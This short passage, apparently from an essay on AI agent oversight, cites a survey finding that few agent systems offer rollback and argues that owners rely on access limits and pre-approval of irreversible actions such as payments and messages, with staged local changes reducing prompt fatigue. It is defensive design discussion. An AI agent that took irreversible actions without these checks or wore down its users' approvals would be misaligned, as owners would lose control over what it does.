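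*Always-On Agents* examined 435 works, and only 27 offered any form of rollback. For payments, messages and disclosures, the owner must therefore rely mainly on limiting access and checking actions beforehand. Staging local changes can make those checks more effective, because an agent that can freely edit files and undo its mistakes needs to ask the user less often, and a user who sees three prompts a day is more likely to notice a wrong recipient than one who sees 300.
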